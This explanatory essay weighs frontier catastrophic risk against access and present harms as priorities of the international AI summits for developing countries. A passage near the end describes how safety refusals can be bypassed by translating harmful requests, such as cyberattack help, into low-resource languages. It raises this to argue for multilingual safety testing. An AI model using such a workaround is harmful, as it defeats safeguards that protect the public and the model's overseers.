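# Catastrophic risk or access to AI: what the international AI summits put first for developing countries

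## What is the dispute about?

AI summits are international meetings where ministers and heads of government discuss artificial intelligence with company executives, researchers and some civil society groups, then publish a joint text. The main series began in Britain in November 2023. One or two governments host each meeting, and no treaty binds those who attend. Since the first summit, people have argued over what the series should put first for developing countries, meaning low- and middle-income states, which many writers call the Global South or the Global Majority. Some want it to concentrate on the danger of catastrophe from the most advanced AI. Others think most of the world more urgently needs the means to use AI at all and protection from the damage it already does.

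Four summits have taken place:

- Bletchley Park, England, 1–2 November 2023: AI Safety Summit
- Seoul, South Korea, 21–22 May 2024: AI Seoul Summit, with the United Kingdom as co-host
- Paris, France, 10–11 February 2025: AI Action Summit, with India as co-chair
- New Delhi, India, 16–21 February 2026: India AI Impact Summit

The Geneva summit follows on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The United Nations co-hosted a separate summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026.

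### How a host sets the agenda

The host decides most of what happens at these summits. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo that draws on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, found that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host country's national priorities. A year and a half later, *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) still described the agendas as host-driven. Political scientists have seen the same pattern elsewhere. *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency* (Tallberg, 2003) examined the chair that rotates among European Union governments, and distinguished between putting a new subject on the agenda, changing the weight of subjects already there, and keeping a subject off.

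A summit sets priorities most directly by choosing which risks to cover. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley meeting, says the meeting would focus on misuse of advanced AI, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of human control over it. It acknowledges misinformation, bias and mass automation as risks, but leaves them to each country's own policy and to existing international forums. The stated reason was to avoid duplicating work already under way.

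Later hosts set different agendas. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* gave innovation and inclusivity the same prominence as safety. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists France's five themes for Paris: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. India set up seven working groups, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). One dealt with safe and trusted AI and another with wider access to computing power and data. The rest covered subjects such as skills, science and economic development.

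The host country also decides who is invited. For the ministers' day at Bletchley, the UK invited 27 countries and the European Union. The list included India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines, but no Caribbean state. A smaller group met at leaders' level on the second day. The invitation list was short compared with the membership of the United Nations, but it included countries outside the main AI policy groups of the time. Michael Frank's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine invited countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, that had no seat in the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. Frank also reported that most of the civil society organisations in town for the summit gathered at the British Library because they had not been invited.

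Session themes then determine what attendees spend their time on. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries, 1 November*, Bletchley's first roundtable discussed the misuse of advanced AI, including threats to biosecurity and cybersecurity. Frank sorted the summit's discussions into four kinds of risk: misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue" AI, and the spread of AI through society. Bias, lost jobs and inequality between countries all had to fit into the last category.

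The draft text is the tool of influence that outsiders see least. Three days before the Paris summit opened, EU officials sent delegations the statement to be adopted there, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It already described, in the past tense, how participants from "XX countries" had gathered in Paris and affirmed their priorities. Drafting ahead is normal in diplomacy, and France had a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions, so the early draft does not prove that one government wrote it alone. But a country that first saw the text that week could do little except sign or stay away. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) objects to this kind of inclusion, in which countries sit on the sidelines of a meeting or sign agreements that others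 have already drafted.

None of these texts is binding. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes governance efforts so far as limited and based on principles, with a global treaty a distant dream. The agenda still seems to matter a good deal, because a voluntary summit has few ways to influence a subject other than by drawing attention to it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, gives the summits three purposes: to share evidence across international divides, to give governments an occasion for announcements, and to help align national rules and agreements with companies. A subject left off the agenda gets less shared evidence, fewer announcements, and less help with alignment.

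Summits do less about subjects outside their scope, but they don't ignore them entirely. At Bletchley, the governments backed a scientific report on advanced AI, and Britain launched an institute to test it. Both were within the summit's scope, but Britain and its partners also announced £80 million for AI development work in Africa, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A place on the agenda doesn't guarantee results either. Several companies that signed safety commitments at Seoul have yet to publish the frameworks they promised, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

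### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the frontier of 2023 is well behind that of 2026. A few companies build these models, mostly in the United States and China, and the hardware is about as concentrated. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. All other countries, rich and poor, share the remaining 10%. A software firm in Nairobi that pays to run its product on an American company's best model is using frontier AI, but it could not have built the model and cannot inspect its inner workings.

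Frontier risk is the danger of severe or catastrophic harm from frontier AI, through deliberate misuse or loss of human control. In 2022, before today's frontier models existed, criminals attacked more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica, a developing country, with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The government declared a national emergency. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, put the cost at about 2.4% of annual GDP and worry that frontier AI could make such attacks more frequent and more severe. Two defences come up often in this debate. Evaluation is structured testing of an AI model for dangerous abilities, failures or weak safeguards. An incident response team is a standing group that detects and contains cyberattacks and similar failures, and repairs the damage.

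Access is a country's practical ability to use, adapt, test and build AI. It requires connectivity, computing power, data, skills and affordable models. Tanner and colleagues report that 2.2 billion people are still offline. To provide computing power, India's government runs a public portal that offers more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, for under 100 rupees an hour, which the Press Information Bureau compares with global rates of more than 200. Open-weight models also provide access, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run and change the models.

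Present harms are the damage that deployed AI already does, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance, disinformation and poor working conditions. For example, a lender in Lagos might buy a credit-scoring program trained mostly on borrowers from other countries, and turn away creditworthy customers as a result. This kind of harm does not require a frontier model. According to the chair's summary, participants at Bletchley discussed biased training data and the effects AI will have on developing countries that have little of the technology needed to build it.

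Capacity building is help with skills, institutions and infrastructure, so that a country can use and govern AI itself. India, for example, is setting up a network of 570 data labs to teach people in its smaller cities to label and organise data for AI. Capacity building overlaps with access, but a country can have access to AI without the capacity to use it. Cheap chips are of little use to a ministry if nobody there can run a model on them or judge whether it works.

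"Safety" causes more confusion than any of these. The British officials who planned Bletchley conceded that AI safety had no universally agreed definition. They defined it broadly, as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, but focused the summit on two kinds of harm. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) also counts ethical, socioeconomic and environmental harms. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to computing power and data is also essential. Two ministers can therefore both demand that a summit put safety first but want quite different agendas.

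### Developing countries are not one bloc

India has a large AI industry. Its government counts about 180,000 start-ups and says nearly 89% of those launched in 2024 used AI in their products or services. These figures come from material promoting India's own summit, but nobody disputes that the industry is large. India asks for access partly as a competitor that wants to build and sell AI.

Kenya builds no frontier AI, but it belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes when Velasco, Martinet and colleagues described the network at the start of 2025. The other members were eight countries and the European AI Office. Wiaterek and colleagues credit the mobile payment service M-PESA with transforming the Kenyan economy, and this reliance on phone payments leaves Kenya heavily exposed if AI makes fraud or attacks on payment systems easier.

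Brazil has the largest economy in Latin America, and so a large home market for AI, but it was not in the safety network. A small island state such as Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has neither a large market nor a place in the network. It cannot spread the cost of a computing centre or a team of security specialists over a large tax base. Costa Rica has five million people, and an attack on the scale of the one it suffered could reach most of the government at once in a country as small as Barbados.

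These differences also affect who gets a voice. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues proposed that a core group of leading AI powers should handle the governance of advanced AI, while a wider set of countries discussed its public benefits on a second track. Their suggested core of 16 members included India, but not Brazil, Kenya or any other country in Latin America or Africa. A reform that gave "the Global South" more influence could therefore benefit India a great deal without benefiting Barbados at all.

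### Two arguments and three questions

Critics say the early summits put the concerns of countries at or near the AI frontier ahead of what poorer countries needed, which was access to AI and protection from present harms. In the critics' view, governments from poorer countries attended, but others had already chosen the subject.

Defenders of summits on frontier risk reply that a catastrophe would spread beyond the country that built the model. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that the risks are likely to fall disproportionately on states with fewer resources to absorb a shock, and that safety measures make lasting adoption of AI possible. If they are right, these summits also serve countries that build no frontier AI.

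The split was still visible in July 2026, when the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. That ranking combines rich and poor governments, so it is weak evidence of what developing countries in particular want.

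Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. The first is what the summits discussed, which is largely a matter of record in their agendas, guest lists and final texts. The second is who would suffer most, and from which harm. Answering it requires evidence about how exposed each country is and how well it could recover, as well as forecasts for catastrophes that have not happened. The third is what a summit can change. A handful of companies decide how carefully to test a frontier model, and most governments have little influence over them. But a government can train its own officials or ban a discriminatory lending program without a summit.

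Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if rich countries chose frontier risk for their own reasons, poor countries might still have the most to lose from a catastrophe. But a voluntary summit might do little to prevent one, in which case an hour of ministers' time on computing power could help Kenya more than an hour on loss of control. On the other hand, if only governments acting together can restrain frontier developers, while development banks can fund connectivity, the hour may be better spent on frontier risk, even for a country whose citizens mostly worry about jobs and fraud.

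## Did the early summits serve rich countries' concerns?

Critics who say the early summits neglected developing countries need three things to be true:

1. Britain, as host, limited the Bletchley summit to dangers from AI models that companies build in a few, mostly rich, places.
2. Developing countries had more pressing concerns.
3. Frontier risk took up attention, money and diplomatic time that those concerns would otherwise have received.

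The claim about scope is the best supported, because the British government stated the scope in writing. Ministers' statements show that developing countries had other concerns, though several of those ministers also seemed glad to discuss frontier risk. The claim that frontier risk displaced other concerns is the weakest, because critics mostly assume it and the available evidence about money suggests otherwise.

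### Who set the scope

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, warned that a narrow focus on frontier AI risked overlooking many other harms. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported this warning and the rival priorities of Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist at University College London, which included election misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy.

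The UK government had left these wider harms to the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima Process, which was drafting a code of conduct for AI developers. British officials could therefore argue that a specialised meeting neglects nobody, because other bodies deal with the rest.

That answer works for only some countries. India had a seat in the Global Partnership on AI and was about to chair it. But Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines, all guests at Bletchley, belonged to none of the forums that Britain had named, so a Kenyan minister who wanted to discuss biased lending software could not do so there. The United Nations was open to everyone, but its advisory body on AI was only just starting work. The answer is more convincing now than in 2023 because the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 member states.

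The narrow scope also affected who took part. Officials planned for about 100 people, from a small number of countries, companies and institutions that had already given the subject some thought. This favoured governments with well-staffed technology ministries. All four official preparatory events had British partners: the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK.

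In *Of Guardrails, Sandboxes & Human Centred Artificial Intelligence*, Akerele-Ogunsiji (2024) lists the eight roundtables of the first day and their chairs. She founded Rise Networks, a Nigerian organisation, and attended at Britain's invitation. Of the four roundtables on risk, three dealt with dangers from frontier models themselves and one with the risks of society adopting them. Two of the eight chairs came from the British government, three from American institutions, and one each from Canada, Singapore and China, with none from Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

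The Seoul summit also divided participants by rank. The leaders' session was for the G7 countries, Singapore, Australia and the heads of international bodies, according to Asia News Network's *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable*. Yang (2024), in *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration*, names the governments that backed the resulting Seoul Declaration, and none is a developing country. Developing countries joined at the ministers' meeting the next day.

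The host did set a narrow scope, and countries at or near the AI frontier had the most influence over the summit. It is less clear that the scope reflected the concerns of rich countries in general, since people in those countries were among its most vocal opponents. In a speech at the American embassy in London on the first day of the summit, the US vice president, Kamala Harris, asked whether it was not existential for an older person to lose a healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, CSIS reported. Most of Europe, meanwhile, builds no frontier AI. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said in New Delhi in 2026 that the global north of AI is "two countries and a few companies".

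### What developing countries asked for

AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing regulation* is the best-known objection, published by twelve organisations and researchers who attended Bletchley. They argued that AI already in use was doing significant damage, for example through software that sets workers' pay, automated decisions about social benefits, and biometric checks on migrants. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, then add independent testing, legal liability, redress for victims, and regulators with the power to punish. They thought this would also help with frontier risk, because a society that cannot deal with its current problems will be unprepared for later ones.

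This is good evidence of present harms but much weaker evidence of what developing countries wanted, because nearly all the signatories worked at American or British institutions. They acknowledged this, calling their views those of "a limited few" and asking governments to hear from more people outside the Global North. One signatory, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, chaired the roundtable on society at Bletchley, so the group was not completely outside the summit.

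Statements by ministers from developing countries are better evidence, and they are mixed. Indonesia's deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, came closest to the critics. According to ANTARA (2023), Indonesia's national news agency, Patria's list of threats included biased algorithms, deepfakes, phishing, job losses and loss of privacy. In a later statement, also reported by ANTARA, Patria asked for technology transfer and a narrower digital divide, and proposed that all countries help draft communiqués. But Indonesia was asking for a larger safety summit with development on the agenda. Patria thanked Britain for holding the first international forum specifically on AI safety, and wanted more countries to join it, as they do at the UN or the G20.

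India's minister of state for information technology, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, sounded more worried about the technology itself. In ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023), he says that governments let innovation get ahead of regulation with social media, which led to toxicity and misinformation, and that India did not want to repeat the mistake with AI. He objected to one or two countries setting the rules and wanted a coalition of nations to do it. He saw frontier risk as a legitimate subject for that coalition and was due to join the roundtable on frontier misuse.

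Nigeria's minister, Bosun Tijani, put economic opportunity first. Arise News quotes him as saying policymakers have a duty to ensure Nigeria can participate in AI and create value from it. In Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'*, Tijani adds that AI's development must be safe, ethical and inclusive. The Philippines' undersecretary for information technology, Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, said in the UK government's *PH AI Leaders engage in roundtable with UK Ambassador* that her country was thankful for its place at the ministers' meeting. She wanted clear standards, shared research, and effective protection against misuse.

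Akerele-Ogunsiji, who is not a minister, gave the clearest support for the focus on frontier AI. She told the roundtable on society that countries with less data and less technical and human capability face a greater risk if frontier AI gets into the wrong hands. In another session she argued that technology is dangerous when most of the people it is meant for have no say in how it develops. She evidently saw no conflict between wanting protection from frontier AI and wanting a say in it.

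Defenders of the summit can also point out that Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). The declaration acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Six months later, most of these countries also endorsed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), as did Mexico, though Brazil isn't listed. Jocelle Batapa-Sigue's *DICT Philippines participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024) presents the Seoul text as building on Bletchley.

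These endorsements show that the governments found the subject acceptable, but not that they would have chosen it. Signing a non-binding text commits a government to little, and guests usually thank their hosts. The Bletchley text also mentioned bias and privacy, so a government could sign it with those in mind. Condia connected Kenya's signature to a problem the country already had. Kenya had recently stopped Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyeballs, from enrolling new users while Kenya investigated privacy and security.

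The developing countries at the Bletchley summit were also untypical, and did not include Chad or Haiti. Only three African countries signed the summit's declaration, and Condia reports that all three ranked among the ten African governments most ready for AI.

Evidence from outside the summits suggests that African officials and researchers wanted a broader version of safety. Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* summarises the four categories of risk in the African Union's AI strategy: environmental damage, such as the water that data centres use; harm to whole systems, such as distorted elections; structural risks, which include cyberattacks, bias and lost jobs; and threats to African values and indigenous knowledge. Cyberattacks were a main concern at Bletchley too, but loss of control over AI has no category of its own. Wilton Park's *Successfully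 Harnessing AI in Africa* (2025), a report on a meeting in December 2024, recommends an African AI Safety Summit, which suggests that participants did not see safety as a rich-world distraction.

Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, was still open to global rules in 2026. She said in New Delhi that a global compact on AI was possible if it combined a few standards that nobody may break with room for different languages, cultures and uses (Digital Watch, *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*, 2026). Rwanda itself prefers to regulate one use of AI at a time, after seeing its risks.

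Developing countries therefore had concerns that Bletchley treated as secondary. Ministers' requests don't show whether those concerns were more pressing than frontier risk, because that depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be for those countries.

### Why the same safety rule can protect one country and not another

The critics' strongest argument doesn't depend on what anyone wants. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Liz Orembo (2026) argues that the usual tools of AI safety work only where strong institutions already exist. Orembo works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy.

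She first separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from an AI system's capabilities, such as deceiving people or helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how an institution uses the system on a particular population. An automated welfare system, for example, may give people no way to appeal. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause this kind of harm, because the tests don't cover how institutions use it.

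Then there is the question of how a safety tool prevents harm at all. Suppose a law makes a lender publish how often its software rejects informal workers. The published figure doesn't get anyone a loan. For that, somebody has to act on it:

- A journalist reads the figure and writes a story that embarrasses the lender.
- A regulator has the staff to investigate and the power to impose a fine.
- A rejected applicant can afford to go to court, and has records that prove an income.

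If the lender expects any of this, it has a reason to fix the software, perhaps before anyone complains. Otherwise, it can publish the same figure every year and change nothing. Orembo writes that the surrounding institutions "convert disclosure into consequences". Risk tiers, legal categories that impose stricter duties on more dangerous systems, depend on institutions in the same way. A company has a strong incentive to put its product in a low tier unless somebody checks.

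A country that copies the rule without the institutions behind it takes on the paperwork but gets little protection. It may even end up worse off if a "low risk" label helps a vendor sell a bad product to a ministry that cannot test it.

The UN's scientific panel on AI found that machine translation had rendered antibiotics as insecticides. Orembo cites this example of medical translation from the preliminary report that the panel presented at the July 2026 dialogue. Developers seldom test their models in the languages where such errors occur, so a standard safety evaluation would probably miss them. A hospital in a country with a strong health regulator could report the mistake, and the regulator could order the tool's withdrawal, but in a rural clinic the only safeguard might be a nurse who happens to notice. Orembo doesn't say how many patients these errors have harmed.

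In Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described a similar danger in Malawi. A pregnant woman might tell an AI advice service that her waters have broken, which means she should go to a health facility. The local-language phrase for waters breaking literally means "thrown away water", so a model working from an English translation could miss the emergency.

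Orembo's mechanism is convincing, although she doesn't compare the same rule in two countries to show how large the difference is. It is also a problem for some of her allies, the signatories at Bletchley, who wanted enforcement, liability and redress for present harms. These need working courts and regulators too. If Malawi's regulators are too weak to use a transparency report, they will also struggle to enforce a new anti-discrimination law.

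The argument is weaker against safety measures that work at the source. If an American company decides not to release a model that could help someone make a pathogen, people in Malawi benefit whether or not Malawi has a good data protection authority. That protection depends on whether anyone can make the company behave, which isn't guaranteed in rich countries either. Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics and safety at the technology company Cognizant, told the same New Delhi session that companies pay no penalty for being unsafe.

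Orembo wants summits to keep discussing frontier models, whose dangers she calls legitimate concerns. She also wants African institutions that can test imported AI in African languages and settings. Since Africa's 54 countries cannot each afford one, she suggests a regional institute under the African Union.

### What did frontier risk take away?

The charge of neglect holds only if the focus on frontier risk deprived developing countries of something, and money is the easiest part to check. Britain put up £38 million of the £80 million for AI development work in Africa, intended to pay for local expertise and computing power, according to the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023). Tijani thanked Britain at the summit for including Nigeria. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* records that the programme was still launching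 projects in New Delhi more than two years later, with Canada, Germany, Japan, Sweden and the Gates Foundation as partners.

Chatham House's *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart* (2024) calls the focus on safety narrow, but credits Britain with combining its safety work with help for poorer countries. Money for frontier safety also supported other research. At Seoul, Britain announced £8.5 million in research grants through its AI Safety Institute, partly to study how AI affects society as a whole. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* (2024), Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data welcomed this as a sign that the summits were paying more attention to known harms.

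This evidence doesn't rule out that the focus on frontier risk hurt developing countries. Governments sometimes announce aid at a summit that they would have given anyway, and a summit on computing power in Africa might have raised far more than £80 million. But the critics also need evidence, such as a comparison of what the same donors spent on AI for development before and after November 2023, or a meeting on access that a government cancelled because its officials were busy with frontier risk. The Bletchley signatories, Orembo and Thigo offer no such evidence.

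The critics have a stronger case about time, since a roundtable on loss of control at a two-day meeting takes time that could go to one on connectivity. The trade-off was not total, though. The UK government's summary as chair recorded that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy as frontier risks, and noted that work on one did not exclude work on the other. A host has an interest in describing its summit as open-minded, but an attendee gave a similar account. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) reports that delegates disagreed about scope, with some pressing for attention to bias and jobs and others for technology transfer. Few denied that these issues mattered. Cuéllar isn't neutral either, since the Carnegie Endowment, which he led, had advised Britain on the summit.

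Thigo makes a subtler argument, which does not depend on missing money. He spoke in New Delhi at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of research organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America. He said the global south had always been excluded from the conversation about safety, and that as far as he knew Kenya was the only global south country in the international network of safety institutes. He called the new group "timely but also late". He wanted more safety work: more people who can attack models to find their weaknesses, more computing power for researchers who evaluate them, and tests that suit local languages and cultures.

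He also said that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, are a form of power because whoever writes them decides which harms count. If that is right, Bletchley's narrow scope could have outlasted the meeting. Britain and the United States announced safety institutes there, and such institutes now test mainly for dangers like cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Later meetings discuss their results as evidence. There is little evidence about harms that nobody tests for, so they look less urgent than they are. Similarly, Costa Rica's science minister said at the UN dialogue in July 2026 that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, evidence about its risks is too.

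This is the most plausible way the focus on frontier risk could have hurt developing countries, but it did so only if a broader summit would have filled the gap. Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission said at the same launch that most models are tested mainly in English, while India alone has 22 official languages. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and Masakhane, a group that develops AI for them, is working on 50. Testing AI in even a fraction of these languages would take years of steady funding, which a different agenda at the two-day Bletchley summit would probably not have produced.

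## What would developing countries gain from putting access first?

AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). The bank says this could happen only if governments act quickly to close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions. Those are some of the oldest problems in development, so the forecast is less bold than it sounds. The bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, makes the more modest and believable claim in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026) that these countries can benefit without large models or big data centres.

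Even modest gains could matter a great deal in a country short of doctors and teachers. The size of the gains depends on what the country already has and what kind of access it gets.

### What a country needs before AI is useful

Suppose an agriculture ministry in a low-income country wants to use AI to answer farmers' questions by phone, in their own language. It needs electricity, a phone network, computing power, a model, and text and recordings in the local language. It also needs staff who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and an institution that will correct mistakes and keep funding the service after the launch. A big improvement in one of these does little for farmers if another is missing.

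In high-income countries, 94% of people use the internet, compared with only 23% in low-income countries, according to UN telecommunications figures cited in *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. A free chatbot could therefore directly reach fewer than one in four people in the poorest countries. It could help more of them indirectly, since a nurse with a connection could use it to treat patients who have none. Services that work by voice call or text message would also help, because many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026).

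Danish also cites an estimate that closing the digital divide by 2030 would cost $2.6 trillion to $2.8 trillion, including infrastructure, affordable devices and training. The £80 million that donors announced at Bletchley for AI development in Africa is less than a twenty-thousandth of that.

Developing countries probably cannot close the gap in computing power. The United States and China have about 90% of the capacity in the world's largest AI supercomputers, and the World Bank projects that the biggest American cloud companies will spend more on new facilities than the GDP of many countries. But the Bank also finds that adopting and adapting AI costs far less than building it.

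The UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts from every region, came to a similar view in a brief on capacity building published the day before the Bridgetown summit. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the brief says a country can use existing AI systems, run or adapt open-weight models, or build its own. To adapt a model, a team rents computing power and trains the model further on local text until it handles the local language or task better. The panel says this can work at modest cost.

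People in poorer countries already use AI, but less than people in richer ones. Between April and June 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South, according to the brief cited in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026). This gap is much narrower than the one in internet use, partly because the Global South includes middle-income countries where most people are online. The World Bank reports that AI use has also surged among firms in developing countries, but that the gaps are wider for more complex uses and small firms use it less than large ones.

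Data gets less attention than chips and may be a better investment. Panellists in New Delhi said that more than 80% of the world's datasets lean towards developed countries and less than 2% represent sub-Saharan Africa, according to Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure* (2026). These numbers are rough because datasets are hard to count, but the region has about 15% of the world's people. The UN panel found that investment is scarcest in data, even though data has the highest value for reuse. For example, a collection of recorded Hausa speech could help to build a farm advice line, then a clinic's appointment system, and then a test of somebody else's model, while the chips that process it will be out of date within a few years.

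Skills are harder to measure. In the World Bank's report, governments in developing countries name skills and connectivity as the main obstacles to using AI in front-line services, and data as the main obstacle in back offices. Some have set large training targets. Boechat reports that Morocco wants to train and certify 200,000 people in AI by 2030.

As for institutions, fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to Inter Press Service, and having a strategy shows intention more than ability. Rich countries' institutions are incomplete too. Among OECD members, which are mostly rich, 83% have a body responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before an agency starts using AI.

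### How good is the evidence that AI helps?

AI tutoring programmes have improved students' learning in several countries, according to the World Bank. In health and agriculture, tools designed for a single task have already brought documented benefits, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the United Nations Innovation Network's summary of the UN panel's brief.

Some AI tools are also likely to bring larger benefits in poor countries than in rich ones. The shortage of radiologists, for example, is worst in low- and lower-middle-income countries. In a London hospital, a specialist can check a chest X-ray for tuberculosis, but in a district with no radiologist, the X-ray may not be read at all. Even a mediocre program for detecting tuberculosis could be useful in such a district, although no specialist would be there to notice its mistakes.

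But very few studies have checked whether AI tools improve patients' health. Only 0.2% of the articles on AI in health care that the World Bank counted measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The bank concludes that few of these tools have been evaluated well enough to justify using them on a large scale.

A tuberculosis program that finds the disease as reliably as a specialist would help patients only if they then got treated. The clinic still has to contact the patient, the patient has to come back, the pharmacy has to have the drugs in stock, and the patient has to take them for months. If any of these steps fails, the patient stays ill, but the program's accuracy score doesn't change. A randomised trial would reveal the failure, because researchers would give the program to some clinics by lottery and, months later, compare the health of patients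 at clinics with and without it.

Tutoring is easier to test, since pupils can sit the same exam before and after. But a trial has to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of extra lessons. If pupils with an AI tutor get two more hours of English a week than everyone else, some of their progress may come from the extra time. A ministry that could spend the same money on teaching assistants needs a trial that compares AI tutors with assistants.

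Some uses of AI have disappointed. The World Bank judges that algorithms that use mobile phone data to identify poor people for assistance are not yet a solution in Bangladesh. One difficulty with any such method is that the poorest households may not own a phone.

A successful pilot can also be misleading, because the team running it often pays for the internet connection, trains the nurses, and sends an engineer when the software breaks. A national programme has to work in ordinary clinics without that help. For tuberculosis screening, the World Bank describes a trade-off between a tool's cost-effectiveness and how easily a health service can extend it to more places. It also warns that AI tools may go unused even where the skills, data and infrastructure are in place.

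The bank expects AI to raise economy-wide productivity much less in developing countries than in rich ones if current patterns of work and adoption continue. A smaller share of jobs in developing countries involves tasks that AI can do. Better access would raise adoption, but would do little for someone who harvests cassava by hand. Having a smaller share of such jobs also gives these countries some protection, since the job losses the bank attributes to ChatGPT have been much heavier in high-income countries.

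Good evidence about AI's harms in developing countries is as scarce as good evidence about its benefits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) says that harms such as disinformation, biometric surveillance and exploitative data-labelling work are under-documented there. It proposed that the New Delhi summit commission a review, led by developing countries, of the benefits and harms of AI in these countries after its release. Such a review would cost little compared with most summit promises, and it would help a health minister decide which of a dozen products to buy.

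### Why language is a problem for both access and safety

AI models perform considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French, according to the UN panel. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the same point about Caribbean creoles in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The main cause is the training data. Developers train models on only a fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and the World Bank finds that a few languages dominate the data.

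When an AI system works poorly for some people, they pay the same price as others for a worse product, which is an access problem. It becomes a safety problem when they act on its answers, for example when a translation turns "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Fluent errors are more dangerous than obviously broken replies because people are less likely to notice them.

The panel also found that users can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests with examples, probably mostly in English and other major languages. The model may understand the same request in a less common language without having learned to refuse it there. This weakness can also put people who don't speak the language at risk, because someone in Europe who wants help with a cyberattack can use a translation program to put the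 request into an African language where the protections are weaker.

Fixing one of the two failures can make the other more harmful. If a developer makes a model much better at Wolof but doesn't extend its safety training to Wolof, the model becomes more useful both to honest users and to anyone trying to misuse it. Developers who add languages therefore have to test whether the model is useful and whether it refuses harmful requests in each one.

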